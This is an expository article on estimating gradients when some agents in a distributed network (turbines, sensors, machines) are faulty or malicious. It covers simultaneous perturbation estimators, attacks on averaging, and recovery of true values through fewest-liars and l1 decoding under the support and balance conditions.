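# Estimating a shared gradient when some agents in a network are faulty or malicious

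## Gradients, agents and faults: the problem

Byzantine-robust gradient estimation is the task of estimating a function's gradient from the measurements and messages of several agents, some of which may be faulty or malicious. The agents can be wind turbines, sensors, phones or computers in a data centre. The subject draws on numerical optimisation and on distributed computing, the field where the term "Byzantine" originated.

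The gradient of a function F of several variables is the list of its slopes, one for each variable. Each slope, or partial derivative, is the rate at which F changes when that variable moves a little and the others stay put. For F(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁ + 3x₂ the gradient is (2, 3) everywhere; for most functions it varies from point to point. Mathematicians write it ∇F(x). As an arrow, it points in the direction in which F rises fastest, and its length is the rate of that rise. Someone who wants to make F small can therefore compute the gradient, take a short step the opposite way, and repeat. Round k of this procedure, gradient descent, is

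x(k+1) = x(k) − η ∇F(x(k)),

where the step size η is a small positive number. To make F large, one adds the step instead.

A person with a formula for F can do all this alone. A group has to cooperate when the knowledge or the control is spread among its members, as is common in wind farms. A turbine takes energy out of the wind and leaves a slower, more turbulent wake, so the setting that gives one turbine the most power may reduce the farm's total power. As Tang, Ren and Li (2020) explain in *Zeroth-Order Feedback Optimization for Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, the air flow is too complex for the turbines to compute how a setting affects power, but each turbine can measure its own output at any time. *On the Design and Analysis of Multivariable Extremum Seeking Control* (2021) considers a case with less information, where only the total power of six turbines can be measured.

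The remaining option is to change the turbines' settings slightly and measure how the power responds. Huang and Grammatico (2026), in *Benchmarking Sequential Feedback Optimization for Wind Farm Power Maximization*, ran such a scheme on a simulated farm of nine turbines. It adds a small sinusoidal variation to each input and estimates the gradient from the measured power, without a model of the air flow. Each update took 0.007 seconds to compute, compared with 20.76 seconds for a controller that predicts the flow, but the constant variation made the farm's output oscillate. This approach assumes that every turbine follows its commands.

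### Two forms of the problem

Let n be the number of agents and q an upper bound on how many are faulty. The problem has two forms, which differ in what the group is trying to find and in the damage a faulty agent can do.

In the shared-function form, one unknown function F depends on the inputs of all n agents. Agent i controls only xᵢ. Every agent sees the value F(x₁, …, xₙ) but not the gradient of F. Reiffers-Masson and Amigo (2022) set out this form in *Online Multi-Agent Decentralized Byzantine-robust Gradient Estimation*. Their test case has six agents, two of them faulty in some runs, and uses the function F(x) = 1/(C − Σxᵢ), where C is a capacity. F rises steeply as the total load approaches C, much like delays on a crowded line.

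They also assume that ∇F(x) = A v(x), where v(x) is a list of d unknown numbers and A is the measurement matrix, which every agent knows. The matrix links the unknowns to what each agent should observe. If d is smaller than n, only some combinations of the n slopes are possible, so a false slope may be inconsistent with the others. In the capacity example, all six slopes equal 1/(C − Σxᵢ)², so A can be a single column of ones and d can be 1. In *Tight Convergence Rates for Online Distributed Linear Estimation with Adversarial Measurements*, Roy, Halder and colleagues (2026) study a closely related problem in which there is no function to probe. Agent i receives random samples of one fixed combination of d quantities, given by row i of A, and the group wants the average value of each quantity.

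In the private-cost form, each agent i has its own cost function fᵢ(x), where x is a list of d numbers that the whole group must agree on. An agent can compute the gradient of its own cost at any x and report it. Liu, Gupta and Vaidya (2021), in *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization*, give the example of people or robots choosing a place to meet, where fᵢ(x) is agent i's cost of travelling to x and the best x minimises the total. Machine learning has the same structure. Each computer or phone holds part of the data, fᵢ(x) measures how badly a model with parameters x fits that part, and the goal is to find one model that fits all of it.

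Once some agents are faulty, "the total" needs a new definition. Honest agents may never learn anything about a faulty agent's real cost, as Liu (2021) notes in *A Survey on Fault-tolerance in Distributed Optimization and Machine Learning*. The usual target is therefore the honest agents' total,

F(x) = Σ fᵢ(x), summed over the honest agents only,

together with its gradient. Even this is too much to ask in general. Su and Vaidya (2015), in *Byzantine Multi-Agent Optimization*, proved that with one or more possible faults no algorithm can minimise the honest average for every choice of convex costs. One can see the trouble in the meeting example. A faulty agent that invents a home address, and then follows the procedure to the letter, sends exactly the messages that an honest agent living there would send. *Resilience in Collaborative Optimization* (2020) shows that the goal becomes attainable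 if and only if the honest agents' costs overlap enough, a property known as redundancy.

The shared-function form has no such difficulty about the target, because F does not depend on what the agents report, and its gradient includes the slopes for the faulty agents' inputs. The difficulty is in measuring the gradient, because a faulty agent can corrupt an honest agent's measurement as well as send a false report of its own. With private cost functions, a faulty agent can only send the false report and cannot affect what an honest agent computes.

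### What a faulty agent may do

The term "Byzantine" comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982). The paper describes generals camped around an enemy city who try to agree on a common plan by messenger, though some of them may be traitors. The generals represent computer components. An honest agent, like a loyal general, follows the prescribed procedure, while a faulty agent, also called a Byzantine agent, may send or do anything, as a traitor may.

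An agent counts as faulty whether or not anyone intends harm, so a stuck sensor qualifies just as a hijacked phone does. *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Online Resource Allocation* (2025) gives both outside manipulation and internal damage as causes. The definition deliberately assumes nothing about how a faulty agent behaves because, as Liu points out, the trusted parts of a system often cannot predict what it will do. A guarantee under this definition therefore applies widely, but a method has to survive the worst case even where the real faults are mild.

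In the shared-function form, Reiffers-Masson and Amigo allow a faulty agent to shift its own input against the procedure, report false values, and know the whole system and algorithm. The shifting alone can make an honest agent report the wrong slope. Take F(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁ + 3x₂ again. Each agent is supposed to toss a coin and shift its input by +0.1 or −0.1. Agent 1 then divides the change in F by its own shift. If both shift by +0.1, F changes by 0.5 and agent 1 gets 5. If agent 2 shifts by −0.1 instead, F changes by −0.1 and agent 1 gets −1. With fair coins these average to 2, the correct slope. Now suppose agent 2 is faulty, knows the result of agent 1's toss and always shifts the opposite way. Agent 1 then gets −1 in every round and honestly broadcasts it, although every shift by agent 2 was an allowed size.

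Most of the private-cost literature gives faulty agents similar powers. In *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Chen, Su and Xu (2017) assume that faulty machines have access to all the data, all the programs and even the random numbers the server draws, and that they can collude. The faulty machines can also misreport the stored data, though they cannot alter it.

### Why the average fails

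One faulty agent can reverse the sign of the gradient estimate if reports are combined in the obvious way, by averaging. Suppose that F(x) = x² and that five agents are at x = 1, where the slope is 2. Four honest agents report 2 and one faulty agent reports −18. The mean is (2 + 2 + 2 + 2 − 18)/5 = −2, which has the right size but the wrong sign. With step size η = 0.25, gradient descent moves x from 1 to 1.5 instead of 0.5, and F rises from 1 to 2.25. In the next round, the honest agents report 3 and the faulty agent reports −27, so the mean is −3 and x moves to 2.25.

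The faulty agent can do this for any target. Write gᵢ for the report of agent i and let agent n be the faulty one. To make the mean equal U, it reports

gₙ = nU − (g₁ + … + gₙ₋₁).

With n = 5 and U = −2, this gives −10 − 8 = −18. The formula also holds when the reports are vectors. Adding more honest agents does not prevent the attack. With 999 honest reports of 2, a single report of −3998 still makes the mean −2.

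Changing the weights does not help either. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that any weighted sum λ₁g₁ + … + λₙgₙ with non-zero weights has the same weakness, because the faulty agent can report

gₙ = U/λₙ − (λ₁g₁ + … + λₙ₋₁gₙ₋₁)/λₙ.

Setting λₙ to zero would solve the problem, but this requires knowing which agent is faulty. Chen and colleagues observe that averaging a random selection of the reports also fails, because the faulty agents have access to the selection.

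The −18 is easy to spot and discard among four 2s because the honest agents agree exactly. When their measurements are noisy or their costs differ, honest reports spread out, and a faulty agent can place its value inside the spread.

Two colluding agents can defeat a rule that is safe against one faulty agent. Blanchard and colleagues show this for the rule that picks the report with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. Suppose five honest agents report 2, one faulty agent reports −70 and another reports −10. The sum of squared distances is 5328 for 2 and 4320 for −10, so the rule picks −10. The report of −70 is too far from the others to be picked, but it moves the mean of all the reports to −10, the value the other faulty agent reported.

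### Assumptions that vary from result to result

Nearly every guarantee requires at least an honest majority, n > 2q, where n is the number of agents and q is the number of faulty ones. *Tolerating Adversarial Attacks and Byzantine Faults in Distributed Machine Learning* (2021) states this condition. If half the agents report a slope of 2 and the other half report −2, the reports look the same whichever half is honest. Many results require a larger honest majority.

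The bound q is usually an input to the method. Chen and colleagues assume that the server can estimate it from past failure statistics. The true number of faults may be lower than q, and no part of the system can detect this.

The problem also depends on whether the same agents stay faulty. If they do, an honest agent never sends false reports, and averaging its reports over many rounds reduces noise. If the set of faulty agents can change every round, any agent's past reports may include false ones.

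Timing matters for a similar reason. In a synchronous system, all agents report in every round, so a method can compare their reports. If only one agent reports at a time, the method can compare the new value only with what the system has stored.

A broadcast is a message that every agent receives in the same form. In the wind-farm example of *Learning generalized Nash equilibria in multi-agent dynamical systems via extremum seeking control* (2020), a central coordinator broadcasts the farm's measured power to the turbines. Over private links, a faulty agent can send different messages to different agents. A trusted server avoids that problem by collecting all the reports in one place, but the server must then never fail.

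| Work | Form | Faulty set | Timing | Who combines the reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Su and Vaidya | private costs | fixed | synchronous | every agent, with links between all pairs |
| Chen and colleagues | private costs | may change each round | synchronous | trusted server |
| Liu and colleagues | private costs | fixed | synchronous | trusted server, or agents with links between all pairs |
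| Reiffers-Masson and Amigo | shared function | fixed | a varying subset is active | every agent, from broadcasts |
| Roy and colleagues | linear measurements | fixed | all together or one at a time | central server |

### Exact recovery and recovery up to an error

Guarantees also differ in how accurate the result must be. Exact recovery means the error shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows, though it need not reach zero after any finite number. Recovery up to an error means the result ends up within some distance ε of the right answer and may never get closer. Liu and colleagues define this weaker guarantee for private costs by requiring that, for every group of n − q honest agents, the output lie within ε of a point that minimises that group's total cost. Setting ε = 0 gives the exact version.

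A small error in the gradient is harmless far from the minimum. Take F(x) = x² again, with an estimate of the slope that may be off by 0.5. At x = 1 the true slope is 2, so the step still goes downhill. Once x is within 0.25 of the minimum, the true slope is below 0.5, and a faulty agent may be able to flip the sign of the estimate. The descent stalls somewhere in this zone, which researchers call an error ball.

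*Resilient Decentralized Preconditioned Stochastic Proximal Optimization with Gradient Sketching over Time-Varying Networks* (2026) proves convergence to an error ball and states that exact convergence is unachievable because faulty agents can't be reliably detected without prior knowledge. Roy and colleagues prove exact recovery with an unknown set of faulty agents, whether the reports arrive together or one at a time. The two results are compatible, though they appear to conflict, because the measurement matrix A is prior knowledge. It determines how honest reports must relate to one another, and if it has enough redundancy, the server can recover the right answer without identifying the faulty agents.

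## Measuring a gradient by perturbing a shared function

Detecting false reports with the matrix A requires reports to compare. In the shared-function form, the agents must produce these reports by shifting their inputs slightly, observing how F changes and calculating the slopes. The result is called a perturbation estimate. How much damage a faulty agent can do depends heavily on how many agents shift their inputs at once.

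### One input at a time

In the simplest experiment, agent i shifts xᵢ by a small amount δ while the others hold still. It then computes

[F(x + δuᵢ) − F(x)] / δ,

where uᵢ is the list with 1 in place i and 0 everywhere else. This is a finite difference. Write ∂ᵢF for the slope of F in xᵢ. Taylor's theorem, which approximates a smooth function near a point from its derivatives there, gives

F(x + δuᵢ) = F(x) + δ ∂ᵢF + (δ²/2) ∂ᵢᵢF + terms of order δ³,

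where ∂ᵢᵢF is the second derivative. After the division, the estimate is off by about (δ/2) ∂ᵢᵢF. For F(x) = x³ at x = 1, where the slope is 3, a shift of δ = 0.1 gives 3.31. Agent i can do better by shifting in both directions and computing [F(x + δuᵢ) − F(x − δuᵢ)]/(2δ). The second-order terms cancel, and the remaining error is proportional to δ². In the same example the estimate is 3.01.

For n inputs, the one-sided version takes n + 1 evaluations of F and the two-sided version takes 2n (Prashanth and Bhatnagar, 2024, *Gradient-based algorithms for zeroth-order optimization*). Evaluations can be slow. In the systems Tang and colleagues study, the agents learn a value only after they have acted, so every evaluation means running the real system with altered inputs. Spall (1998), in *An Overview of the Simultaneous Perturbation Method for Efficient Optimization*, gives the example of timing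 a road network's traffic signals using daily traffic data. Spall estimates that finding a good overall strategy would take years or decades by changing one signal at a time, but several months by changing them all together.

### All inputs at once

James Spall proposed the method behind that saving, simultaneous perturbation, in 1992. In each round, every active agent i does the following:

1. It tosses a fair coin to draw Δᵢ = +1 or −1.
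2. It shifts its input from xᵢ to xᵢ + δΔᵢ.
3. It observes the new value of F and computes the reading zᵢ = [F(x + δΔ) − F(x)]/(δΔᵢ), where Δ is the list of all the draws.

It may seem odd that this works, since the change in F mixes the effects of everyone's shifts. Taylor's theorem shows what happens to the mixture. Expanding F and dividing by δΔᵢ gives

zᵢ = ∂ᵢF + Σ (Δⱼ/Δᵢ) ∂ⱼF + (δ/2) ΣΣ (ΔⱼΔₗ/Δᵢ) ∂ⱼₗF + terms of order δ²,

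where the single sum runs over all j other than i and the double sum over all j and l. The term ∂ᵢF is the slope that agent i wants. Each ratio Δⱼ/Δᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, because the coins are independent, so the single sum averages to zero. The double sum does too. Reversing every coin leaves ΔⱼΔₗ unchanged but flips the sign of Δᵢ, and the reversed set of draws is just as likely as the original. On average, then, the error is of order δ², provided that F has continuous third derivatives. Reiffers-Masson and Amigo state a looser bound, proportional to δ, which is enough for their purpose because their theorem lets δ shrink to zero.

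Li, Lam and Peng (2026), in *Near-Oracle Robustification of Finite-Difference Stochastic Gradient Estimators via Cheap Pilot Calibration*, work out the leading part of this bias exactly. For agent i it is

(δ²/6) (∂ᵢᵢᵢF + 3 Σ ∂ᵢⱼⱼF), with the sum over all j other than i.

The formula is derived for the two-sided version, but by the coin-reversal argument the one-sided version has the same average. The mixed derivatives ∂ᵢⱼⱼF, which do not appear when inputs move one at a time, can increase the error. In the six-agent capacity example, F(x) = 1/(C − Σxᵢ), with δ equal to 1% of the spare capacity C − Σxᵢ, the formula gives an average error of 0.16% of the slope, compared with 0.01% for a two-sided finite difference that moves one input at a time.

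The bias is usually small compared with the scatter. Even when the agents measure F perfectly, agent i's reading has a variance of about Σ(∂ⱼF)², summed over the other active agents. In the earlier example with F = 2x₁ + 3x₂, agent 1's honest readings of 5 and −1 have a variance of 9. If all n agents are active, the variances add up to (n − 1)‖∇F‖², where ‖∇F‖ is the length of the gradient. *Revisiting Zeroth-Order Optimization* (Ma and Huang, 2025) proves that no other way of drawing random shifts gives a smaller total among two-evaluation estimates that are right on average as δ shrinks. In the capacity example, a typical reading is off by 2.2 times the slope itself, and reducing the typical error to a tenth of the slope requires averaging 500 rounds. If the six agents took turns instead, they would get all six slopes almost exactly from seven evaluations.

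Spall justifies moving together by arguing that minimising F does not require an accurate gradient at every step, because the errors of many small steps largely cancel. In a simulated wastewater plant run by a neural network with 412 adjustable weights, simultaneous perturbation used 2 evaluations per step and two-sided finite differences used 824. The two methods were about equally accurate after the first few steps, but over 80 steps simultaneous perturbation used 160 evaluations and finite differences used 65,920.

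Measurement noise is the other reason. Suppose each measurement of F has an independent error with variance σ², and the group can run K two-sided experiments. If everyone moves in every experiment, the noise adds σ²/(2Kδ²) to the variance of each slope estimate. If the agents take turns, each has only K/n experiments to average, so the added variance is n times as large. Either way, reducing δ magnifies the noise but lowers the bias. Li and colleagues show that the best δ is proportional to K^(−1/6) and that the mean squared error then falls as K^(−2/3).

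Their formulas show that the better scheme depends on the function. For the six-agent capacity function, with many experiments and the best δ for each scheme, moving together gives a mean squared error about 1.9 times that of taking turns, because the mixed derivatives add to the bias. For a sum of six separate functions with equal third derivatives, moving together gives an error about 3.3 times smaller.

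| Method | Evaluations for n slopes | Average error | Total variance if F is measured exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| One input at a time, one-sided | n + 1 | order δ | none |
| One input at a time, two-sided | 2n | order δ² | none |
| All inputs at once, one- or two-sided | 2 | order δ² | about (n − 1)‖∇F‖² |
| All inputs at once, single measurement | 1 | order δ² | about nF²/δ² |

The last row shows a variant from *A One-measurement Form of Simultaneous Stochastic Approximation* (Spall, 1997), in which each agent divides F(x + δΔ) by δΔᵢ without first subtracting F(x). This leaves an extra term, F(x)/(δΔᵢ), which averages to zero but is very large when δ is small. With F(x) = 10 and δ = 0.1, it is +100 or −100. The variant is mainly useful when a system changes too fast for two successive measurements to be comparable.

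The draws are ±1 because each agent divides by its own shift, and a draw close to zero would produce an enormous reading. Spall's convergence conditions rule out normal and uniform draws for this reason.

### What a faulty shift can do

The cancellation depends on every other agent's shift being independent of Δᵢ. A faulty agent j need not toss a coin at all. Let its shift be δbⱼ, where bⱼ can be any number. Since Δᵢ is +1 or −1, dividing by it is the same as multiplying by it, and the faulty agent adds

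bⱼ Δᵢ ∂ⱼF

to the reading of honest agent i, apart from terms that shrink with δ.

Suppose F = 3x₁ + 5x₂. When both agents are honest, agent 1 reads either 8 or −2, which average to the correct slope of 3. Now let agent 2 shift by 2δΔ₁, twice agent 1's shift. F then changes by 3δΔ₁ + 10δΔ₁ = 13δΔ₁, so agent 1 reads 13 in every round. This consistency makes the false value look more dependable than the scattered honest readings. Agent 2 can produce any reading U by making its shift (U − 3)/5 times agent 1's.

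A faulty shift that is large but unrelated to Δ₁ does much less harm. If agent 2 always shifts by +2δ, agent 1 reads 13 when Δ₁ = +1 and −7 when Δ₁ = −1. The average is still 3, but the variance is 100, compared with 25 for two honest agents, so agent 1 needs four times as many rounds for the same precision. In general, an independent bⱼ adds (∂ⱼF)² times the average of bⱼ² to the variance and does not change the mean.

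This holds exactly only when F is linear. If F is curved, a steady shift by agent 2 makes agent 1 measure the slope at a slightly different point, which adds an error of about δb₂∂₁₂F. The error is small as long as the faulty shift is comparable to δ. A faulty agent that can make very large moves could displace the system so far that the slope there is useless. It could also keep enlarging its shifts. If b₂ grows in proportion to √k, where k is the round number, the average of agent 1's readings never settles, even when F is linear.

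To bias the readings through small shifts, agent 2 must therefore know something about Δ₁ before it moves. It might know the random number generator that agent 1 uses, or it might move second and infer Δ₁ from the change in F. For example, if F rises by 3δ when agent 1 shifts, Δ₁ was +1. Private draws and strictly simultaneous shifts would prevent both. Reiffers-Masson and Amigo allow any reading taken while a faulty agent is active to be an arbitrary number, and do not rely on private draws or simultaneous shifts.

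One faulty agent can also mislead several honest agents by different amounts with a single shift. Let F = 3x₁ + 5x₂ + 4x₃, and let agent 2 shift by δ(2Δ₁ − Δ₃). The change in F is then δ(13Δ₁ − Δ₃). Agent 1's readings average 13 and agent 3's average −1, but the true slopes are 3 and 4. The two honest agents are correctly measuring the function 13x₁ − x₃, and they cannot tell from their readings that it is the wrong function. For a given shift, the errors are proportional to the faulty agent's own slope, so an agent whose input barely affects F needs large shifts to cause the same errors.

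A false report is simpler, because agent 2 can broadcast a slope of 50 for its own input without knowing any agent's coin toss. The lie affects only one number, but no other agent can repeat the measurement, because only agent 2 controls x₂.

### Activation patterns

The activation pattern is the set of agents that shift their inputs in a given round. In Reiffers-Masson and Amigo's model, the pattern changes at random from round to round. The probabilities for the next pattern depend only on the current one, and every pattern on a fixed list keeps recurring. The model is meant for systems such as wireless networks, where not all links can be active at once, or networks where agents pass a token and only its holder may act.

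When agents move one at a time, a faulty agent spoils only its own reading. The other inputs stay fixed during an honest agent's turn, so its slope estimate has an error that shrinks with δ and no scatter from the other agents. When many agents move together, one faulty agent can spoil every reading in the round. This risk rises quickly with group size. If two of six agents are faulty, a random pair includes at least one of them 60% of the time, a random group of three does 80% of the time, and a group of five always does.

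The protection from taking turns depends on the model's assumption that a faulty agent can alter its input only when it is active. If a hijacked turbine could also change its settings during another turbine's turn, it could distort that turbine's reading, as in the two-agent example. Something outside the agent's control, such as a lock on its input, has to enforce the turns.

With such enforcement and accurate measurements, moving one agent at a time is cleaner and safer. Larger groups are worth the risk mainly when the measurements are noisy or when F would drift before every agent had taken a turn. Small groups are a compromise. The equivalent in single-computer optimisation is the k-sparse Rademacher vector, which shifts k randomly chosen inputs by ±1 times the step and leaves the rest unchanged. *Stochastic Zeroth Order Gradient and Hessian Estimators* (2022) uses it for comparison.

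No activation pattern gives a trustworthy measurement of a faulty agent's own slope, so the group has to infer that slope from the honest agents' readings, using the relation ∇F(x) = A v(x).

### Sparse gradients from few perturbations

Fewer measurements can also be enough when the gradient is nearly sparse, meaning that most of its entries are close to zero. *Gradient Estimation with Simultaneous Perturbation and Compressive Sensing* (Borkar, Dwaracherla and Sahasrabudhe, 2015) considers such a case, a function with thousands of inputs, only a few of which have much effect at any given point. Compressive sensing recovers a sparse list of numbers from far fewer measurements than the list has entries. If at most s of the n entries are non-zero, roughly s log(n/s) suitably random measurements are enough.

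Their method works as follows:

1. Draw m random directions r₁, …, rₘ, each a list of n independent normal numbers, with m much smaller than n.
2. Draw m signs Δ₁, …, Δₘ, shift the whole input by δ(Δ₁r₁ + … + Δₘrₘ), and measure the change in F.
3. Divide that one change by δΔᵢ for each i from 1 to m. By the same cancellation as before, the result yᵢ is on average close to the slope of F along direction rᵢ.
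4. Repeat with new signs and the same directions, and average each yᵢ.
5. Among all gradients z that match the averaged measurements to within a tolerance, choose the one with the smallest Σ|zᵢ|.

Step 5 finds a sparse answer because minimising a sum of absolute values tends to set most of the entries to exactly zero. The averaging has to come before step 5 because that step is not linear, so errors that average to zero in its input may not average to zero in its output. The proof of the error bound requires a number of repeats that grows as m³ for a fixed measurement error.

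In simulations with 25,000 inputs and 50 directions, the method had consistently lower errors than plain simultaneous perturbation, which adds noise to almost all of the 25,000 entries. This advantage depends on the gradient being sparse. With 10,000 inputs and 50 directions, the error rose once the gradient had too many non-zero entries, and further averaging did not help. Borkar and colleagues also used the estimates to minimise a function of 25,000 inputs. This took 489 seconds, compared with 9,000 seconds using exact gradients. A version that cut step 5 short at each descent step took 39 seconds.

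None of this protects against faulty agents. With fewer measurements than unknowns, some gradient fits any set of measurements, so a false measurement causes no inconsistency. Suppose the true gradient is (4, 0, 0) and the two directions are (2, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 1). The correct measurements are 8 and 4, and step 5 recovers (4, 0, 0). If a faulty agent changes the second measurement to 16, step 5 returns (0, 8, 0), which is just as sparse and fits just as well. The tolerance does not help, because it allows only for errors of limited total size, and a faulty agent can report a false value of any size.

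The method would also be fragile in a group because the shift of each input depends on all m signs. Every agent, including faulty agents that could exploit the signs, would have to know them in advance.

Reiffers-Masson and Amigo's algorithm generalises this estimator. It keeps the ±1 shifts but applies the sum of absolute values instead to the mismatches between the readings and the values that A v predicts. The gradient can then have any number of non-zero entries, but the false readings must be sparse, and the group needs more readings than unknowns.

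## Recovering true values from redundant measurements

With more readings than unknowns, the relation ∇F(x) = A v(x) becomes a system of equations that true reports satisfy and false reports usually break. Write yᵢ for the report of agent i. An honest agent reports (Av)ᵢ, which is entry i of the list Av, and a faulty agent reports anything it likes. Together the n reports are

y = Av + e,

where e is the list of errors. Entry eᵢ is zero if report i is true, and at most q entries are non-zero. Every agent knows A and y. No honest agent knows which entries of e are zero, and the task is to find the d unknowns in v.

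We assume for now that true reports are exact. The number of false reports is q, including honest agents' readings that a faulty shift has made false.

*Decoding by Linear Programming* (Candès and Tao, 2004) studies the same equation as a communication problem. A sender encodes the d numbers in v as the longer list Av, and the receiver has to recover v even though the channel has replaced some entries of Av with arbitrary values. A is an error-correcting code that uses real numbers in place of the usual zeros and ones.

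### When two explanations fit the same reports

Suppose agents 1, 2 and 3 measure an unknown v₁, agents 4 and 5 measure another unknown v₂, and at most one agent's report is false. Agents 1 to 4 report 0 and agent 5 reports 1. Then v₁ must be 0, but v₂ could be 0 if agent 5 is faulty or 1 if agent 4 is faulty. No method can tell which, even though four of the five agents are honest.

Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012) proved in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* that some method can correct any q errors if and only if, for every non-zero z, the list Az has more than 2q non-zero entries. This is the support condition, since the support of a list is the set of positions where it is not zero. If z is the difference between two candidates for v, then Az is the difference between the reports that honest agents would send in each case. The condition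 therefore rules out this kind of ambiguity by requiring any two candidates to imply different reports from more than 2q agents.

To see why the condition is necessary, suppose it fails for some z. Split the agents for which Az is non-zero into two groups, K and L, with at most q agents in each. Now let the agents in K report their entries of Az, and let everyone else report 0. Two explanations fit:

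- v = 0, and the agents in K are faulty.
- v = z, and the agents in L are faulty, because they should have reported their entries of Az and reported 0 instead.

Each explanation needs at most q false reports. The data are identical under both, so any method returns the same answer and is wrong under at least one.

The condition is also sufficient. Suppose two different candidates v and v′ both fit the reports, with errors e and e′ that have at most q non-zero entries each. Then Av + e = Av′ + e′, so A(v − v′) = e′ − e. The right-hand side has at most 2q non-zero entries, which the condition rules out.

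In the five-agent example, z = (0, 1) gives Az = (0, 0, 0, 1, 1). This vector has two non-zero entries, but correcting one error requires at least three.

Equivalently, any n − 2q rows of A must determine v by themselves. The redundancy condition for private cost functions, covered in a later section, uses the same number, n − 2q.

### Fewer than half, and often far fewer

Az has only n entries, so for any choice of A, the support condition requires 2q < n, which is the usual honest-majority condition.

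With several unknowns the limit is lower. Choose any d − 1 rows of A. Setting those entries of Az to zero gives d − 1 equations for the d numbers in z, and such a system always has a non-zero solution. Some Az therefore has at most n − d + 1 non-zero entries, and the support condition requires

q ≤ (n − d)/2.

Ten agents can correct at most four false reports when there is one unknown, three when there are four unknowns, and none when there are nine. If all n slopes of F can vary independently, then d = n and the group cannot correct any false reports. The six-agent capacity example has d = 1, so its agents can correct at most two false reports, which is the number of faulty agents in Reiffers-Masson and Amigo's runs.

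Meeting this limit requires a suitable matrix as well as enough agents. In *Robustness to Sparse Adversarial Corruption in Arbitrary Linear Measurements*, Halder, Reiffers-Masson and colleagues (2025) show that a matrix of independent normal random numbers reaches it with probability 1. The five-agent matrix above does not. The limit of (5 − 2)/2 allows one error, but this matrix cannot guarantee full recovery from one error. It still protects v₁, and a later section discusses such partial recovery.

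*State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (Wei Liu, 2025) gives a theorem that produces a list of candidate states, including the true one, even when most of the sensors are under attack. The paper calls the state correctable in this case, which appears to contradict the limit of one half, but the theorem doesn't identify which candidate is true. In one example with two of three sensors under attack, the candidates are (1, 2), (4, 2) and (3, 2), and (1, 2) is correct. To choose among candidates, Liu looks for a value that occurs more than once in a similar list. This can work against attackers who do not coordinate. Colluding attackers can make one false state occur repeatedly, and by the argument about two explanations, no other rule can guarantee the right choice against them.

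### Looking for the fewest false reports

If the support condition holds, one can recover v by choosing the candidate that makes the fewest reports false. This method, called fewest-liars decoding, minimises the number of non-zero entries of y − Av. The true v makes at most q reports false, so the chosen candidate does too. Under the support condition, only one candidate can do this, so the chosen candidate must be v. Fawzi and colleagues prove that fewest-liars decoding corrects as many errors as any method can.

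The same reasoning gives a test for any candidate. If the support condition holds and the candidate leaves at most q mismatches, it is the true v, however it was found. The decoder does not need to know q, although the guarantee depends on it.

Take four agents and two unknowns, with

A = rows (2, 0), (0, 2), (1, 2), (−2, 1).

This matrix comes from Thoppe's *Distributed Network Tomography*, a set of slides on finding the delays of individual network links from the delays of whole paths. Let v = (1, 1), so the true values are 2, 2, 3 and −1, and let agent 3 report 13 instead of 3. Any two reports determine a candidate for v. Agents 1 and 2 give (1, 1), which also fits agent 4's report and so would make only agent 3's report false. Pairing agent 3 with agent 1, 2 or 4 gives (1, 6), (11, 1) or (3, 5) respectively, each of which would make the other two reports false, so the decoder returns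 (1, 1).

For four agents, this means trying six pairs. In general, one can try every set of d rows that determines a candidate, but the number of sets grows quickly, reaching about 5 × 10²⁰ with 100 agents and 20 unknowns. A cleverer search may be much faster on a particular matrix, but the general problem is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size.

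### Adding up absolute errors instead

Candès and Tao avoid the search by replacing the number of mismatches with their total size. Least-absolute-error decoding, or ℓ1 decoding, chooses the v that minimises

Σ |yᵢ − (Av)ᵢ|.

This function is convex, so it has no false valleys in which a downhill search could get stuck. It is also equivalent to a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves efficiently. Introduce an extra variable tᵢ for each report, require

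−tᵢ ≤ yᵢ − (Av)ᵢ ≤ tᵢ,

and minimise the sum of the tᵢ. At the minimum each tᵢ equals the size of mismatch i.

Minimising absolute values instead of squares makes the estimate less sensitive to large errors in individual reports. In the four-agent example, ℓ1 decoding returns exactly (1, 1). Least squares, which minimises Σ (yᵢ − (Av)ᵢ)², returns about (2.11, 3.22), and its estimate gets worse as agent 3 exaggerates more. Under least squares, a report's influence on the fit grows with the size of its mismatch. With absolute values, the influence has a fixed size, and only its direction depends on whether the report is too high or too low.

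This is easiest to see when all the agents measure the same number, so that A is a single column of ones. Suppose the true value is 2 and the five reports are 2, 2, 2, 50 and 50. For v between 2 and 50, the sum of absolute errors is

3(v − 2) + 2(50 − v) = v + 94,

which is smallest at v = 2. Moving v up by one unit brings it closer to two reports and further from three. The result is the median, the middle report in order of size, and it stays at 2 if the faulty agents replace 50 by a million. The mean of the five original reports is 21.2. With a third false report of 50, the median would be 50.

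### The balance condition

The support condition guarantees that the reports contain enough information, but it does not guarantee that ℓ1 decoding will find v. For that, A has to meet the balance condition: for every non-zero z and every set K of q rows,

Σ |(Az)ᵢ| over the rows in K < Σ |(Az)ᵢ| over the rows outside K.

In other words, suppose the unknowns change by any nonzero z, so that the agents' readings change by Az. The q largest absolute values in Az must add up to less than half of the total. Fawzi and colleagues prove that ℓ1 decoding corrects every pattern of q errors if and only if this condition holds.

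*Why it is sufficient.* Let K be a set of q rows that contains all the false reports. At the true v, the mismatches are just the errors, so their total is Σ |eᵢ| over K. Any other candidate has the form v + z with z non-zero, and its mismatches are eᵢ − (Az)ᵢ. Outside K the errors are zero, so the total there is Σ |(Az)ᵢ|. Inside K, the total is at least Σ |eᵢ| − Σ |(Az)ᵢ|, because |a − b| is never less than |a| − |b|. Adding the two parts gives at least

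Σ |eᵢ| over K + [Σ |(Az)ᵢ| outside K − Σ |(Az)ᵢ| over K].

The balance condition makes the bracket positive, so every other candidate does worse than v. The size of the errors never enters the comparison.

To see why the condition is necessary, suppose it fails for some z and K. Let the true v be 0, and let the agents in K report their entries of Az while the honest agents report 0. The total mismatch is Σ |(Az)ᵢ| over K for the candidate 0, and Σ |(Az)ᵢ| outside K for the candidate z. The second sum is no larger than the first, so ℓ1 decoding ranks z above 0 or ties them.

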